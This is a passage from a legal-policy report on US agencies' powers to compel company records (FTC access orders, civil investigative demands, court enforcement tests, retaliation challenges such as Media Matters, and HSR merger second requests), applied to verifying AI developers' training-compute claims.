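In February 1957 Senator John Bricker introduced *S. 1023* to widen the access clause. He did so "by request", which usually means that a senator is acting for someone else. The bill would have removed the words limiting access to a company "being investigated or proceeded against". The FTC could then have claimed access to the documentary evidence of any corporation, including a suspect's suppliers and customers.

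However, the bill may have been aimed mainly at subpoenas. Section 9 lets the FTC subpoena "such documentary evidence", and a recipient could argue that "such" refers back to the documents of companies under investigation. Removing the limit from the access clause would have ended that argument, which fits the bill's stated purpose of clarifying the FTC's power to compel production. Congress did not make the change. The limit was still in the U.S. Code in 2025, and the notes to section 9 list amendments only in 1970 and 1975.

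Four years after Bricker's bill, a federal court in Pennsylvania considered what the FTC could do with documents once it had them. Judge Wood (1961), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard American, Inc.*, dealt with five subpoenaed companies. Their lawyer agreed that the FTC could make them produce their records, and said investigators were welcome at their place of business. But he denied that the FTC could keep the records to copy them or take them from Philadelphia to Washington.

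Wood found nothing in section 9 that expressly settled the matter. He reasoned that the Act would fail in its purpose if the FTC had no reasonable way to examine what it obtained. He worried that the FTC could paralyse a business by taking documents needed for daily work, but he saw no such danger here. He let the FTC take copies or originals to Washington for up to 30 days and invited the companies to return to court if this seriously disrupted their business.

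The decision gives only indirect guidance on the access clause because the FTC had used subpoenas. A developer can now copy its usage logs without giving up the originals, so Wood's worry about disruption would rarely apply to those logs. Disputes over where officials may examine material are more likely for material too sensitive to leave the company's control, such as a model's trained parameters or its source code.

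### Electronic files and recent use

The FTC has since adapted its rules to electronic records. An access order can now require a company under investigation to open its files, "including electronic media", for examination and copying. This wording seems broad enough for the FTC to ask a developer for a login with read access to its training logs, although the developer could contest the order in court.

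The FTC's *Rules of Practice* (2012) also added a rule that lets the agency demand documents, electronic media and other objects for inspection, testing or sampling. One aim was to ensure that companies used workable methods to search their own files. The rule is unusually relevant to compute verification because it lets the agency test the search itself instead of relying on a sworn promise that nothing is missing. An FTC expert could, for example, sample a developer's storage to check for logs that the company's search had missed.

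Crowell & Moring, a law firm, objected that staff could use the rule to demand servers, hard drives or backup tapes just to see whether they held anything interesting. It also warned that a company might first have to review an entire system for privileged material. The FTC replied that it would tailor any testing to the investigation and that a separate team could filter out privileged documents. It cited the access clause and its CID power over physical objects as its authority, and adopted the rule unchanged. The objection has some force because the demand it describes resembles the one Holmes rejected in 1924. Sampling a system to test a specific search would be easier to defend.

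The access clause has two further limits that matter for compute. It applies only to a company under investigation, so the FTC could not normally use it on a cloud provider that only rented out its chips. The FTC must also use CIDs to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it could not use the clause or a special report to investigate whether a developer had deceived its customers about training compute. The same restriction applies to the 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports is about unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC could still use a CID to demand electronic media for sampling.

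The FTC has at least kept the access power ready for use. In 2012 it allowed its General Counsel to start enforcement proceedings over access orders without a commission vote, according to Crowell's *FTC Finalizes Changes to Rules Governing Investigatory Procedures*. But there is no clear public example of the FTC using the access clause in recent decades. FTC investigations are generally confidential, so a company may have complied with an access order without the public knowing.

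## How courts enforce and limit civil demands

If a company refuses to comply with a civil investigative demand (CID), the agency has to ask a federal district judge to order compliance, as it does under the access clause. The company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order, and the judge can then fine it until it complies.

According to *DOJ and FTC Antitrust Investigations* (Bush, 2024), a guide for company lawyers, the FTC usually sues to enforce a demand only after it has extended the deadline and cooperation has broken down. In October 2023 it sued Total Wine & More, a drinks retailer that held evidence in an investigation of one of its suppliers. The FTC said Total Wine had failed to comply for more than four months and refused, without a good reason, to search files that employees kept themselves. The same refusal by an AI developer could hide a lot of evidence, since engineers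 may keep notes on training runs in their own folders.

### Asking to cancel or narrow a demand

A company normally has 20 days to petition to quash (cancel) or modify a CID from either agency. It takes objections to a Justice Department CID straight to a federal judge.

A company that objects to an FTC civil investigative demand (CID) first petitions the Commission. If the commissioners reject the petition, the company ordinarily has to wait for the FTC to sue to enforce the CID before it can repeat its objections to a judge. The FTC has said its lawyers will begin enforcement within 30 days of any deadline the commissioners set when they rule on a petition. In the meantime the company can hold back the disputed material without penalty, but it doesn't know whether a court will make it comply.

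### The test in Oklahoma Press and Morton Salt

When an agency does sue, the judge applies a test that the Supreme Court developed in the 1940s. The Labor Department had demanded records from newspaper publishers to find out whether they were breaking the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage and hour law. The publishers called this a fishing expedition. They also argued that the Act did not apply to them and that a court had to settle this before they handed anything over.

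The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). Justice Wiley Rutledge noted that no official had tried to enter the publishers' premises or seize their papers against their will. He considered a demand for records a search only by analogy. A judge can therefore enforce one without the probable cause that a warrant requires, as long as Congress has authorised the investigation for a purpose it may pursue and the documents are relevant. The agency must also describe the documents adequately and not ask for too much.

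The case applies readily to the FTC because Congress had borrowed the FTC Act's enforcement provisions for the wage law. Rutledge also found that the wage law contained the explicit language Holmes had wanted in *American Tobacco*.

The usual test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). A judge should enforce a demand if the subject is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court added that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. Compute verification has much the same purpose, so the Constitution seems to leave room for routine checks on compute claims. The civil investigative demand (CID) statutes are narrower, since they require the agency to name the suspected violation.

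According to Bush, courts will enforce a civil investigative demand (CID) if the agency has authority to investigate and the material is not plainly irrelevant. This test is much easier to meet than probable cause, because an agency can send a CID to find out whether there was a violation.

The publishers' second argument matters for any law with a compute threshold. A developer might refuse to produce records by arguing that its model is below the threshold, so the law doesn't apply. *Oklahoma Press* suggests that a judge would reject this argument, because the regulator needs the records to find out whether the law applies.

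### A demand for a year of cluster logs

Suppose a developer advertises that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and a former engineer tells the FTC that this total leaves out reinforcement learning. The FTC opens a deception case and sends the developer a CID for the 2025 records of the software that assigns jobs to chips on each of the developer's computing clusters. For every job, the FTC demands the start and end times, the number and type of chips, and the account that submitted it.

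The FTC has authority over deceptive practices, but the developer might argue that its statement was not materially deceptive because no customer cared about the compute figure. A judge would probably leave that question for the deception case, much as the Supreme Court refused to decide first whether the wage law covered the publishers.

The demand is also definite, since it names one kind of record, one year and a short list of details. A demand for "all documents concerning compute" would be much easier to challenge.

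The parties would probably argue most about relevance. Developers use the same clusters to train models and to run finished ones for customers, so many of the entries would have nothing to do with training. The developer might offer to produce only the entries for training jobs. The FTC could answer that it can't check whether the total is complete if the developer decides which jobs count as training. A judge would probably accept the FTC's argument, perhaps after letting the developer remove customers' names.

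The engineer's tip would help the FTC rebut a claim that its demand is a fishing expedition, but *Oklahoma Press* does not require the agency to have a tip. A prosecutor seeking a warrant for the same logs would need evidence of a crime such as fraud, and a single tip about an omitted training stage might not be enough.

### Burden, privilege and trade secrets

A company can also object that a demand is too burdensome. Judges expect compliance to be some burden, so the company generally has to show that complying would seriously disrupt its business. A demand for scheduling records would rarely meet that standard, because software creates them automatically and an engineer can export them. The objection would be stronger if the FTC asked for a year of second-by-second readings from every chip. The FTC could avoid that objection by asking for hourly totals.

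Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice, not the facts behind it. A developer could withhold its lawyer's memo on whether a model crossed a legal threshold, but not the logs the lawyer used.

Privilege claims can still delay an agency's investigation. In October 2020 the Justice Department sued the consulting firm Bain & Company over documents it wanted for its review of Visa's plan to buy Plaid, a financial technology company. The Department alleged that Bain was withholding important documents on unsupported claims of privilege. It dropped the case against Bain thirteen days later, after suing to block the deal. The Department had to decide whether to challenge the merger while the dispute over Bain's documents was still unresolved.

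AI developers would probably worry most about trade secrets, because their logs could show competitors how much computing they devote to each stage of training. Bush lists privilege, relevance and burden among the grounds for cancelling a CID, but not secrecy. A CID can even override a court's protective order keeping evidence confidential in a private lawsuit, although the company that first produced the evidence can object.

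Despite the confidentiality rules, CID material can become public if an agency uses it in court. A developer would therefore probably do better to negotiate how officials handle the logs than to refuse to produce them. For example, it might let the FTC's expert study them on a computer the developer controls.

### Retaliation and Media Matters v. FTC

A recipient may also be able to defeat a demand by showing that the agency sent it for an improper purpose, such as punishing speech. This is hard because judges presume that officials act in good faith. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours recipients, notes that courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's demand and almost never block one before the agency has sued to enforce it. In 2025, however, a court barred the FTC from enforcing a CID against Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the press, before the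 FTC had sued to enforce it.

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, had shown advertisements next to antisemitic posts. X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records. Federal courts blocked both demands as likely retaliation. On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a CID for twenty categories of material, including the group's budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources and the documents exchanged in its lawsuits with X over advertiser boycotts.

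The FTC did not state what conduct it was investigating or which law Media Matters might have broken, although section 20 of the FTC Act requires it to state both. It attached only a general resolution that covered any violation of any law the agency enforces. The commissioners had adopted that resolution 16 months before Media Matters published its article.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the CID on 15 August 2025. She called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the ACLU of D.C.'s account, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend her order during the appeal, but the court refused by two votes to one (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

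The majority thought Sooknanan could reasonably infer retaliation from several facts together. The CID was broad and unexplained, and it followed nearly two years of lawsuits and demands over the same article. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. He had also hired people who had publicly attacked Media Matters. The judges stressed that their ruling was preliminary and the facts unusual, and that Media Matters would still have to prove retaliation at trial.

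Judge Justin Walker's dissent set out the agency's case, arguing that an agreement among advertisers to boycott a platform can violate antitrust law, and that Ferguson had promised to investigate such agreements and then done so. Only one of the investigation's seventeen outstanding CIDs had gone to Media Matters. Walker found no statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker before the investigation began. He pointed out that Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, had often criticised Facebook and other large technology companies by name before pursuing cases against them. His comparison has some force, because most regulators take office with public views about the industries they oversee. But it doesn't explain why the FTC left out the reasons Congress required it to give.

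The appeals court never made a final ruling on the injunction. The FTC withdrew the CID on 16 April 2026, soon after a hearing on the appeal. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reported that the FTC told the court a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved its concerns about Media Matters. Media Matters (2026) said that the FTC wanted to avoid losing. Under a settlement announced on 4 May, the FTC promised never to reissue the CID or send the group a substantially similar one.

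### The medical organisations' cases

Three days later, the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) won similar injunctions. The FTC had sent them CIDs while investigating medical guidance on care for transgender patients. Chief Judge James Boasberg found "extensive evidence of animus and wafer-thin justifications" in WPATH's case, according to The Advocate's *Federal judge blocks FTC probes into trans medicine groups*.

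His injunction did not stop the FTC and several states from suing WPATH in Texas in June 2026. They alleged that it had falsely claimed a medical consensus, as reported in Law360's *FTC Claims Trans Health Org. Lied About Medical Consensus*. WPATH asked the court in Washington to stop the Texas case. The FTC replied in its *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) that the injunction covered a single CID, which the agency had since withdrawn. An agency that loses a dispute over a CID can therefore still sue if it has enough evidence from other sources.

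A third case, brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics, shows how uncertain the limits are. *FTC's Gender Care Policy Might Not Sink Probe, Judge Says* (Foretek, 2026) reported that at a hearing in May 2026, the judge wondered whether it would set a bad precedent to call a CID retaliatory just because FTC officials had issued a policy statement attacking gender care. But *Judge Questions FTC's Motives in Third Transgender Probe Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the judge also seemed to doubt that this investigation differed from the others.

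The Academy had also told the FTC that it gave its guidance away for free and sold no medical products or services to patients, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Civil Investigative Demand to American Academy of Pediatrics*. A commercial AI developer could hardly make the same argument.

### First Choice and challenges before enforcement

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *FTC v. Claire Furnace* (1927), recipients of an FTC demand must normally wait for the agency to go to court before they can challenge it, on the theory that the demand can't hurt them until then. The D.C. Circuit made an exception for Media Matters because the group had already been harmed. Other groups had stopped working with it, and it had held back from reporting on the FTC. Without the exception, a judge might never have reviewed the CID if the FTC had never sued.

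The Supreme Court took a similar view on 29 April 2026 in a case about a state's demand. New Jersey's attorney general was investigating whether First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that opposes abortion, had misled people. He demanded its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that the demand would scare donors away. The lower courts dismissed the case because no state court had yet ordered First Choice to comply.

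All nine justices disagreed and held that First Choice could sue. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the harm began when the attorney general made the demand and lasted as long as the demand was outstanding. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Court also rejected the argument that a later promise not to publish the donors' names had cured the harm. In its formal judgment, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), the Court returned the case to the appeals court without deciding whether the demand was lawful.

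*Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reported that Media Matters cited *First Choice* two days after the decision to support its own early challenge. The decision weakens the idea that an unenforced demand is harmless. But the FTC had also argued that Congress intended recipients to raise their objections only in an enforcement case. The D.C. Circuit had called that argument unlikely to succeed, and *First Choice*, which concerned a state's demand, did not settle it.

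Early challenges also burden investigators. The FTC told the D.C. Circuit that halting one part of a large investigation would be difficult, and more so if other recipients also sued. The majority gave this little weight because the FTC had offered no evidence for it. The disruption could still become a problem if many companies sued as soon as they received a CID. Recipients answer that, without early challenges, an agency can harm them with the demand alone and never defend it in court. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), a law firm's briefing, predicts that the ruling will give recipients with a First Amendment objection more leverage to narrow a demand.

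For now, these cases mainly help recipients when a demand threatens their speech or associations. A developer that objects only to the cost of producing cluster logs would still have to petition the FTC and wait for it to sue. The developer might have a better case for suing early if it had recently criticised the administration, or if the FTC asked for the views of the developer's staff on AI policy.

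Outside evaluators such as METR may have a stronger claim than developers, because they publish research and a broad demand for their communications could discourage engineers from talking to them. Courts are still deciding how much harm a recipient must show. On 6 October 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel asked a lawyer for the news-rating company NewsGuard how an FTC investigation had harmed the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

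### How long a contested demand takes

The recent cases give a rough idea of the delay. The dates come mainly from court rulings and two Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse case summaries, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* and *Endocrine Society v. Federal Trade Commission*.

| Stage | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| FTC issues a CID and rejects a petition to quash it | Media Matters | 66 days |
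| Company fails to comply and the FTC sues | Total Wine | More than four months |
| District judge rules on an urgent motion | Media Matters | 32 days |
| District judge rules on an urgent motion | Endocrine Society | 72 days |
| Appeal | Media Matters | Eight months without a final ruling before the FTC withdrew the CID |

Suppose a developer petitions the Commission and loses after 66 days, the FTC takes another 30 days to sue, and a judge rules as quickly as in the two urgent cases. The first court order would then come about four to six months after the CID. It would probably take longer, because the commissioners may allow extra time to comply and a judge may treat an ordinary enforcement case as less urgent. If the developer appealed and persuaded a court to suspend the order during the appeal, the dispute could easily last more than a year. The Justice Department could save some time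 because it doesn't have to rule on a petition before going to court.

A developer could finish a training run and release the model well within that time. A regulator checking an old claim could wait, provided the developer kept its logs. Computer systems often delete old logs automatically, so officials would need to start the investigation by telling the developer to preserve them, before any argument about whether it has to hand them over.

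## Second requests in merger review

A company that contests a CID gains time, but in merger review delay hurts the company. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act, section 7A of the Clayton Act) bars companies from completing most large mergers until they have notified both antitrust agencies and waited. If one of the agencies sends a second request, a demand for more information about the deal, the companies can't close until they comply and a further waiting period ends. Companies that want to close therefore have a reason to answer, so the agency doesn't need to enter their offices or ask a court to enforce the demand.

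### Why Congress made companies wait

Before 1976, companies could merge first and deal with antitrust objections afterwards. According to the FTC and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the agencies often had to fight long lawsuits over deals that had already closed. Even when they proved a merger illegal, judges were often unwilling to unwind it. Congress wanted the agencies to examine deals while they could still stop them easily.

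The waiting period gives companies a strong reason to cooperate because delay is expensive. Lenders charge for keeping money available, employees of the target company may leave, and merger contracts usually set a date after which either side can walk away. Mondaq's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments* reported that Paramount agreed to pay shareholders of Warner Bros. Discovery $650 million for every quarter their merger remained incomplete, starting in October 2026. That is about $7 million a day. A lawsuit by state attorneys general, rather than a second request, was holding up that merger, but the cost of waiting would be the same.

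### The filing and the first 30 days

Whether companies have to file depends on the value of the deal and, for smaller deals, on the companies' sales and assets. The FTC adjusts the thresholds every year. In February 2025 it raised the minimum deal value from $119.5 million to $126.4 million.

The buyer and the seller normally each file with both agencies. They provide data about their businesses, the industry and the deal, along with certain internal documents, such as analyses of competition prepared for executives or directors. These documents can be revealing because companies usually write them to help decide on the deal, not to persuade a regulator.

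The first waiting period lasts 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer (an offer to buy shares directly from shareholders) or a bankruptcy sale. The agencies can end the period early, and in fiscal year 2025 they granted 265 of 911 requests to do so.

During these 30 days, staff may send the companies a voluntary access letter asking for more information. If staff are close to an answer but short of time, the buyer can withdraw and resubmit its filing, which starts a new 30-day period. Companies often prefer this to a second request.

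### What a second request demands

The FTC or the head of the Antitrust Division must send the second request before the first waiting period ends. It can go to either company and to its officers, employees and agents. The agency can request only material relevant to the proposed acquisition.

In a second request, the agency typically asks for business plans, sales data, internal messages and written answers about the market. If a cloud company wanted to buy an AI developer, the agency might ask how much computing the developer used and whether other suppliers could provide it. The developer's training logs would be relevant to those questions. An official who only wanted to check the developer's public claim about training compute would find it harder to justify demanding the logs.

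The first draft of a second request is usually broad, so the company's lawyers try to narrow it. As with a CID, they negotiate over whose files the company will search and for which years, but also over search terms and software. Because the company knows much more than the agency about which employees kept which documents, it can propose a list of employees that looks reasonable but leaves out someone important. Agency staff may need organisation charts and interviews to notice the omission.

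If staff won't narrow the request, the company can appeal to a senior official at the same agency who isn't directly responsible for the case. This official decides whether the request is unreasonably cumulative, unduly burdensome or duplicative. But arguing delays the company's own deal, so it often gains more by compromising. In the meantime, the agency can send CIDs to customers and competitors to test the merging companies' claims.

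### Certification and the second waiting period

When a company has finished its response, it certifies that it has substantially complied. Once both sides have certified, the agency has another 30 days. In a cash tender offer or bankruptcy sale, it has 10 days after the buyer complies.

A company can achieve substantial compliance without producing every document, but if its response is incomplete, it must submit a statement of the reasons. This lets an honest company proceed when a computer failure has destroyed some of its records, and the agency learns about the gap. A similar statement would be useful for compute claims when a developer no longer has its old training logs.

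If a company fails to comply substantially, the agency can ask a federal court to order compliance. The court must also extend the waiting period until the company complies, but in a tender offer it can't extend the period because of the target's failure. Otherwise, a company resisting a hostile takeover could block it by refusing to answer.

By the end of the second waiting period, the agency has to decide whether to sue, settle or let the deal proceed. In a settlement, the companies often agree to sell part of the combined business. As *Testing the Boundaries of Section 7 and Hart-Scott-Rodino* (2024) explains, the companies can close without violating the HSR Act if the period ends with no injunction in place. The agency may still challenge the merger later, but it would face the problems Congress was trying to avoid in 1976.

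An agency that sues still has to persuade a judge. In 2025 the FTC sued to stop the medical-device company Edwards Lifesciences from buying a competitor, JenaValve. The judge blocked the deal and the companies abandoned it. The FTC lost its case against the private equity firm GTCR's purchase of Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but it credits the lawsuit with prompting GTCR to sell part of a competing business. The FTC can also try merger cases before its own administrative judges, but Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving to challenge mergers only in federal court.

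### Timing agreements and a worked example

Thirty days is often too short for the agencies to read the response and prepare a lawsuit. They therefore ask companies to sign a timing agreement promising not to close the deal for a certain period after certifying compliance. The companies give up some legal rights but get a clearer schedule and more time to persuade the agency not to sue. Staff who run out of time may recommend a lawsuit just to keep the deal from closing.

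In July 2026 the Antitrust Division announced that it was returning to "targeted" second requests. Under this approach, a timing agreement lists the documents most likely to resolve the Division's concerns, and the companies produce those first. After reading them, the Division can close the investigation, change the request or insist on full compliance. This could save both sides a lot of work if staff choose the right documents.

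The table below follows an imaginary deal in which a cloud company buys an AI developer. In this example, the companies take about six months to comply with the second request and promise not to close the deal until 60 days after the second waiting period ends.

| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Both companies file | The first 30-day waiting period begins |
| 9 February 2027 | The FTC sends a second request, a day before the period ends | The companies still can't close |
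| 10 August 2027 | Both companies have certified substantial compliance | The second 30-day waiting period begins |
| 9 September 2027 | The second waiting period ends | The HSR Act no longer bars closing, but the timing agreement does |
| 8 November 2027 | The extra 60 days end | The companies can close unless the FTC has obtained an injunction |

The process takes about ten months, and the companies' own response accounts for six of them. They could shorten it by producing documents faster.

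### How often it happens and what it costs

In the year to September 2025, the agencies received 3,851 filings on 2,006 deals with a combined value of about $2.5 trillion. They could send second requests in 1,944 of these deals and did so in 41, or 2.1%. The share has ranged from 1.6% to 3.0% over the past ten years. Second requests are more common in very large deals, and the agencies sent them in four of the 19 worth more than $10 billion.

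The agencies took public enforcement action against 18 deals that year, two of which the companies had not reported under the HSR Act. The 18 include deals that led to lawsuits or settlements and deals that companies abandoned or restructured because of the agencies' concerns. Some of the investigations began in earlier years, so the figures don't show what share of the 41 second requests led to action.

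Major US merger investigations have lasted roughly a year on average in recent years, according to law firms that track them. Mondaq's *Transparency in Merger Enforcement* reported that timelines remained long in the third quarter of 2025. The agencies often close an investigation without a public statement, so these surveys rely partly on company announcements and press reports. According to Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report Vol. 5* (2026), official statements covered only a fraction of the known second-request investigations that closed in 2025.

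Companies can spend millions of dollars in legal fees responding to a second request. This may be a minor expense in a $10 billion merger, but a $5 million bill would be more than 3% of the price of a $150 million company. The parties to a small deal may therefore abandon it rather than comply, even if the deal would have done no harm.

### Penalties and confidentiality

Violating the HSR Act carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day, and officers and directors can be personally liable. The FTC set this figure in January 2025, and National Law Review's *Analyzing Whether an HSR Filing Is Necessary* still listed it as the maximum in September 2026. This maximum is about 76 times the daily penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order. A year-long violation could cost up to $19.4 million, less than Paramount would owe for three days of delay.

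The penalty also applies to companies that start combining before the waiting period ends. In January 2025 the government accused three oil companies, XCL, Verdun and EP Energy, of doing this. EP had allegedly let the buyer's side take over significant parts of its daily operations before the $1.4 billion deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million. Without this rule, companies could get most of the benefits of a merger while still waiting for permission.

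The agencies generally don't seek a penalty if a company forgot to file, reports its mistake promptly, explains it and has not broken the rules before. They received 31 late filings of this kind in fiscal year 2025. Staff look for unreported deals by reading the news and trade publications and taking tips from competitors, customers and suppliers.

The HSR Act exempts filings and responses to second requests from public records requests. The agencies can make the material public only when it is relevant to an administrative or court case, and Congress can also obtain it. Unlike the FTC's rules for CIDs, the Act has no clause letting the agencies pass the material to state law enforcement. Several states have passed laws requiring companies to send merger filings to the state attorney general as well.

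### The dispute over the filing form

The agencies tried to get more information at the first stage with a longer form, which took effect on 10 February 2025. It required companies to say more about their ownership structure, the proposed deal and the markets they compete in. The agencies argued that the previous form, nearly 50 years old, was not good enough for screening modern deals.

On 12 February 2026, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the federal court in eastern Texas vacated the rule that created the new form. The HSR Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may violate antitrust law. Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* explains that the judge found the FTC had neither met this standard nor shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the extra costs. The FTC had estimated that the new form would cost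 companies three times as much as the old one.

The judge paused the ruling for seven days so that the FTC could seek relief from the appeals court, the Fifth Circuit. Mondaq's *HSR in Turmoil* reported that on 19 February, a day before the pause was due to end, the Fifth Circuit temporarily kept the new form in force. The court later lifted that order, and the old form returned. The agencies said they would still accept the new form from companies that chose to use it.

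In November 2026 companies still had to use the old form. The Fifth Circuit had put the FTC's appeal on hold until 31 December while the agencies considered their next step, according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. The FTC had asked for public comments in March and was considering a new rule. Staff can still request some of the information missing from the old form in voluntary access letters, as Hunton's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* points out, or in a second request.

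The judge objected to requirements that applied to every filer, including the roughly 98% whose deals never receive a second request. The agencies can much more easily justify detailed questions about one suspicious deal. A regulator that wanted detailed compute reports from every developer would probably face the same argument about cost, and would need evidence that the extra detail helped it find false or incomplete claims.

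### The Amedisys certificate

A company that badly wants a deal can still submit an incomplete response. In 2023 the home-health company Amedisys agreed to sell itself to UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, for $3.3 billion. That December, Amedisys certified that it had complied with a second request from the Justice Department. The department alleged that millions of documents were missing and that Amedisys had not disclosed the deletion of others.

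Skadden's *DOJ Secures a $1.1 Million Fine From Amedisys for Deficient Second Request* (2025) describes an email problem that lasted about 30 days in May and June 2023, when the two companies were negotiating the merger. Amedisys had not recovered the affected emails when it signed the certificate. It had also produced no paper documents and no text messages from more than half of the employees whose files it was supposed to search.

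Amedisys would have had difficulty claiming that it had no paper documents, because its chairman had recently published a book discussing the importance of his handwritten notes. Davis Polk's *DOJ announces $1.1 million penalty for false second request certification* adds that Amedisys already knew about the email problem but did not submit the required statement explaining what was missing. According to the government, the company tried to fix its response only after officials confronted it months later.

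The missing types of records could matter a great deal. Amedisys had earlier planned to merge with another company, OptionCare, and two Amedisys executives acknowledged in handwritten notes that the OptionCare deal would have been better for employees and patients. The government cited these notes in its complaint, published as the Justice Department's *United States, et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated, et al* (2025). An agency that had read only emails and presentations might never have seen them.

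The Justice Department and four states sued to block the merger on 12 November 2024, about eleven months after Amedisys certified compliance. They proposed a settlement in August 2025, and a judge approved it in December. UnitedHealth and Amedisys agreed to sell at least 164 home-health and hospice locations, and Amedisys agreed to pay $1.1 million and train some of its employees in antitrust compliance.

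The $1.1 million penalty equals about 21 days of fines at the current maximum rate, and about 0.03% of the deal's price. The long delay probably cost the companies more, but much of it came from the lawsuit over competition, so it is hard to say how much the false certificate cost them. A company that expects a similarly small fine might decide that certifying early is worth the risk.

### Early certificates and too many documents

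Companies can also legally put pressure on the agency by complying quickly without signing a timing agreement, which gives it only 30 days to decide whether to sue. Staff who suspect that the response is incomplete must find the gaps and persuade a court to extend the period, while preparing a case against the merger.

Important documents are harder to find in a very large response. If a company produces a million documents, twenty lawyers who each read 500 a day would need 100 working days to read them all. Search software can shorten this considerably, but it can miss messages in which employees use code words or discuss a competitor without naming it. A company can therefore hide an important document among many others almost as well as by withholding it.

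Training compute is easier to check in this respect, because a computer could add up the chip-hours in a developer's usage logs and flag gaps between dates. Staff wouldn't have to read every entry, but they would still need to find out whether the developer had produced logs for all of its clusters.

### Altered documents at the first stage

False filings can prevent the agency from sending a second request. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the private equity firm KKR over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. According to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026), the government alleged that KKR had altered documents in its filings for eight deals, left out required documents for ten, and failed to file for two.

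Nixon Peabody's *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026) reports that, in at least two of the deals, the government believed the missing or altered documents hid a "roll-up" strategy, in which an investor buys many small competitors one at a time so that no single purchase looks important. A document describing the plan would have given staff a reason to look more closely, but they might not think to ask for the original if an altered version looked complete.

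KKR agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million. This is more than 20 times any earlier HSR penalty, but less than half the maximum of over $650 million that the government had sought. The Justice Department's *Stipulation and Order* (2026) provides for a 60-day public comment period before a judge can enter the final judgment. The settlement would also release KKR and the companies it owns from any other HSR filing claims that arose before the lawsuit. The penalty's size should worry other large filers more than the Amedisys fine did, but the government brought the case more than two years after the last of the deals.

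### Deals that never reach the agencies

The HSR Act can delay only deals that companies have to report, which gives them a reason to keep the price just below the reporting threshold. Edwards paid $115 million, plus milestone payments of about $1.8 million, for the heart valve developer JC Medical when the threshold was $119.5 million. It also promised to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech. The next day, Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only US competitor at the clinical-trial stage.

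The government argued that the investment was part of the price, which would have taken the deal well over the threshold. Under the HSR rules, the agencies must look at the substance of a deal if companies have structured it to avoid filing. Edwards and Genesis denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a combined $12 million, and a judge entered the settlement on 3 November 2026. The penalty was the largest ever for failing to file. A developer could similarly split one training run into several and report each as a separate run below a compute threshold.

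Other arrangements may fall outside the HSR Act. National Law Review notes that companies in the AI industry are trying licensing agreements, alliances and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's key staff instead of buying the start-up. These can bring many of the benefits of a merger without a review.

Even an ordinary merger review would reveal little about most training runs, because the Act exempts goods that companies buy in the ordinary course of business, which should normally include AI chips. A developer could spend billions of dollars on chips, build its own data centre and train a much larger model without having to file.

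## Criminal cartel cases: insiders, grand juries and search warrants

Merging companies answer a second request because they can't close their deal until they do. Members of a price-fixing cartel don't need government clearance, and prosecutors could use their records to send them to prison. The Antitrust Division therefore investigates cartels with the tools prosecutors use against other crimes, including search warrants.

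### What the Division prosecutes as a crime

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Any violation can in theory be a crime, but the Division generally prosecutes only "per se" violations, which are agreements that courts presume to be harmful and condemn without examining their effects. According to Chambers' *Cartels 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, these are agreements among competitors to fix prices or wages, rig bids or divide up markets. The Division does not treat information sharing alone among competitors as a crime, although it can bring a civil suit over it.

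An individual faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A company can be fined up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. The average prison sentence between 2020 and 2025 was 17 months. To win a conviction, prosecutors must convince every juror of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in a civil case the government only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. Prosecutors normally have five years from the cartel's last unlawful act to bring charges.

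Staff usually choose between the civil and criminal tracks early. An investigation formally becomes civil when they issue a CID or a second request, and criminal when they issue a grand jury subpoena. The Division doesn't always prosecute price fixing criminally. Greenberg Traurig noted that it could have treated the egg producers' alleged collusion as a crime but filed a civil suit instead.

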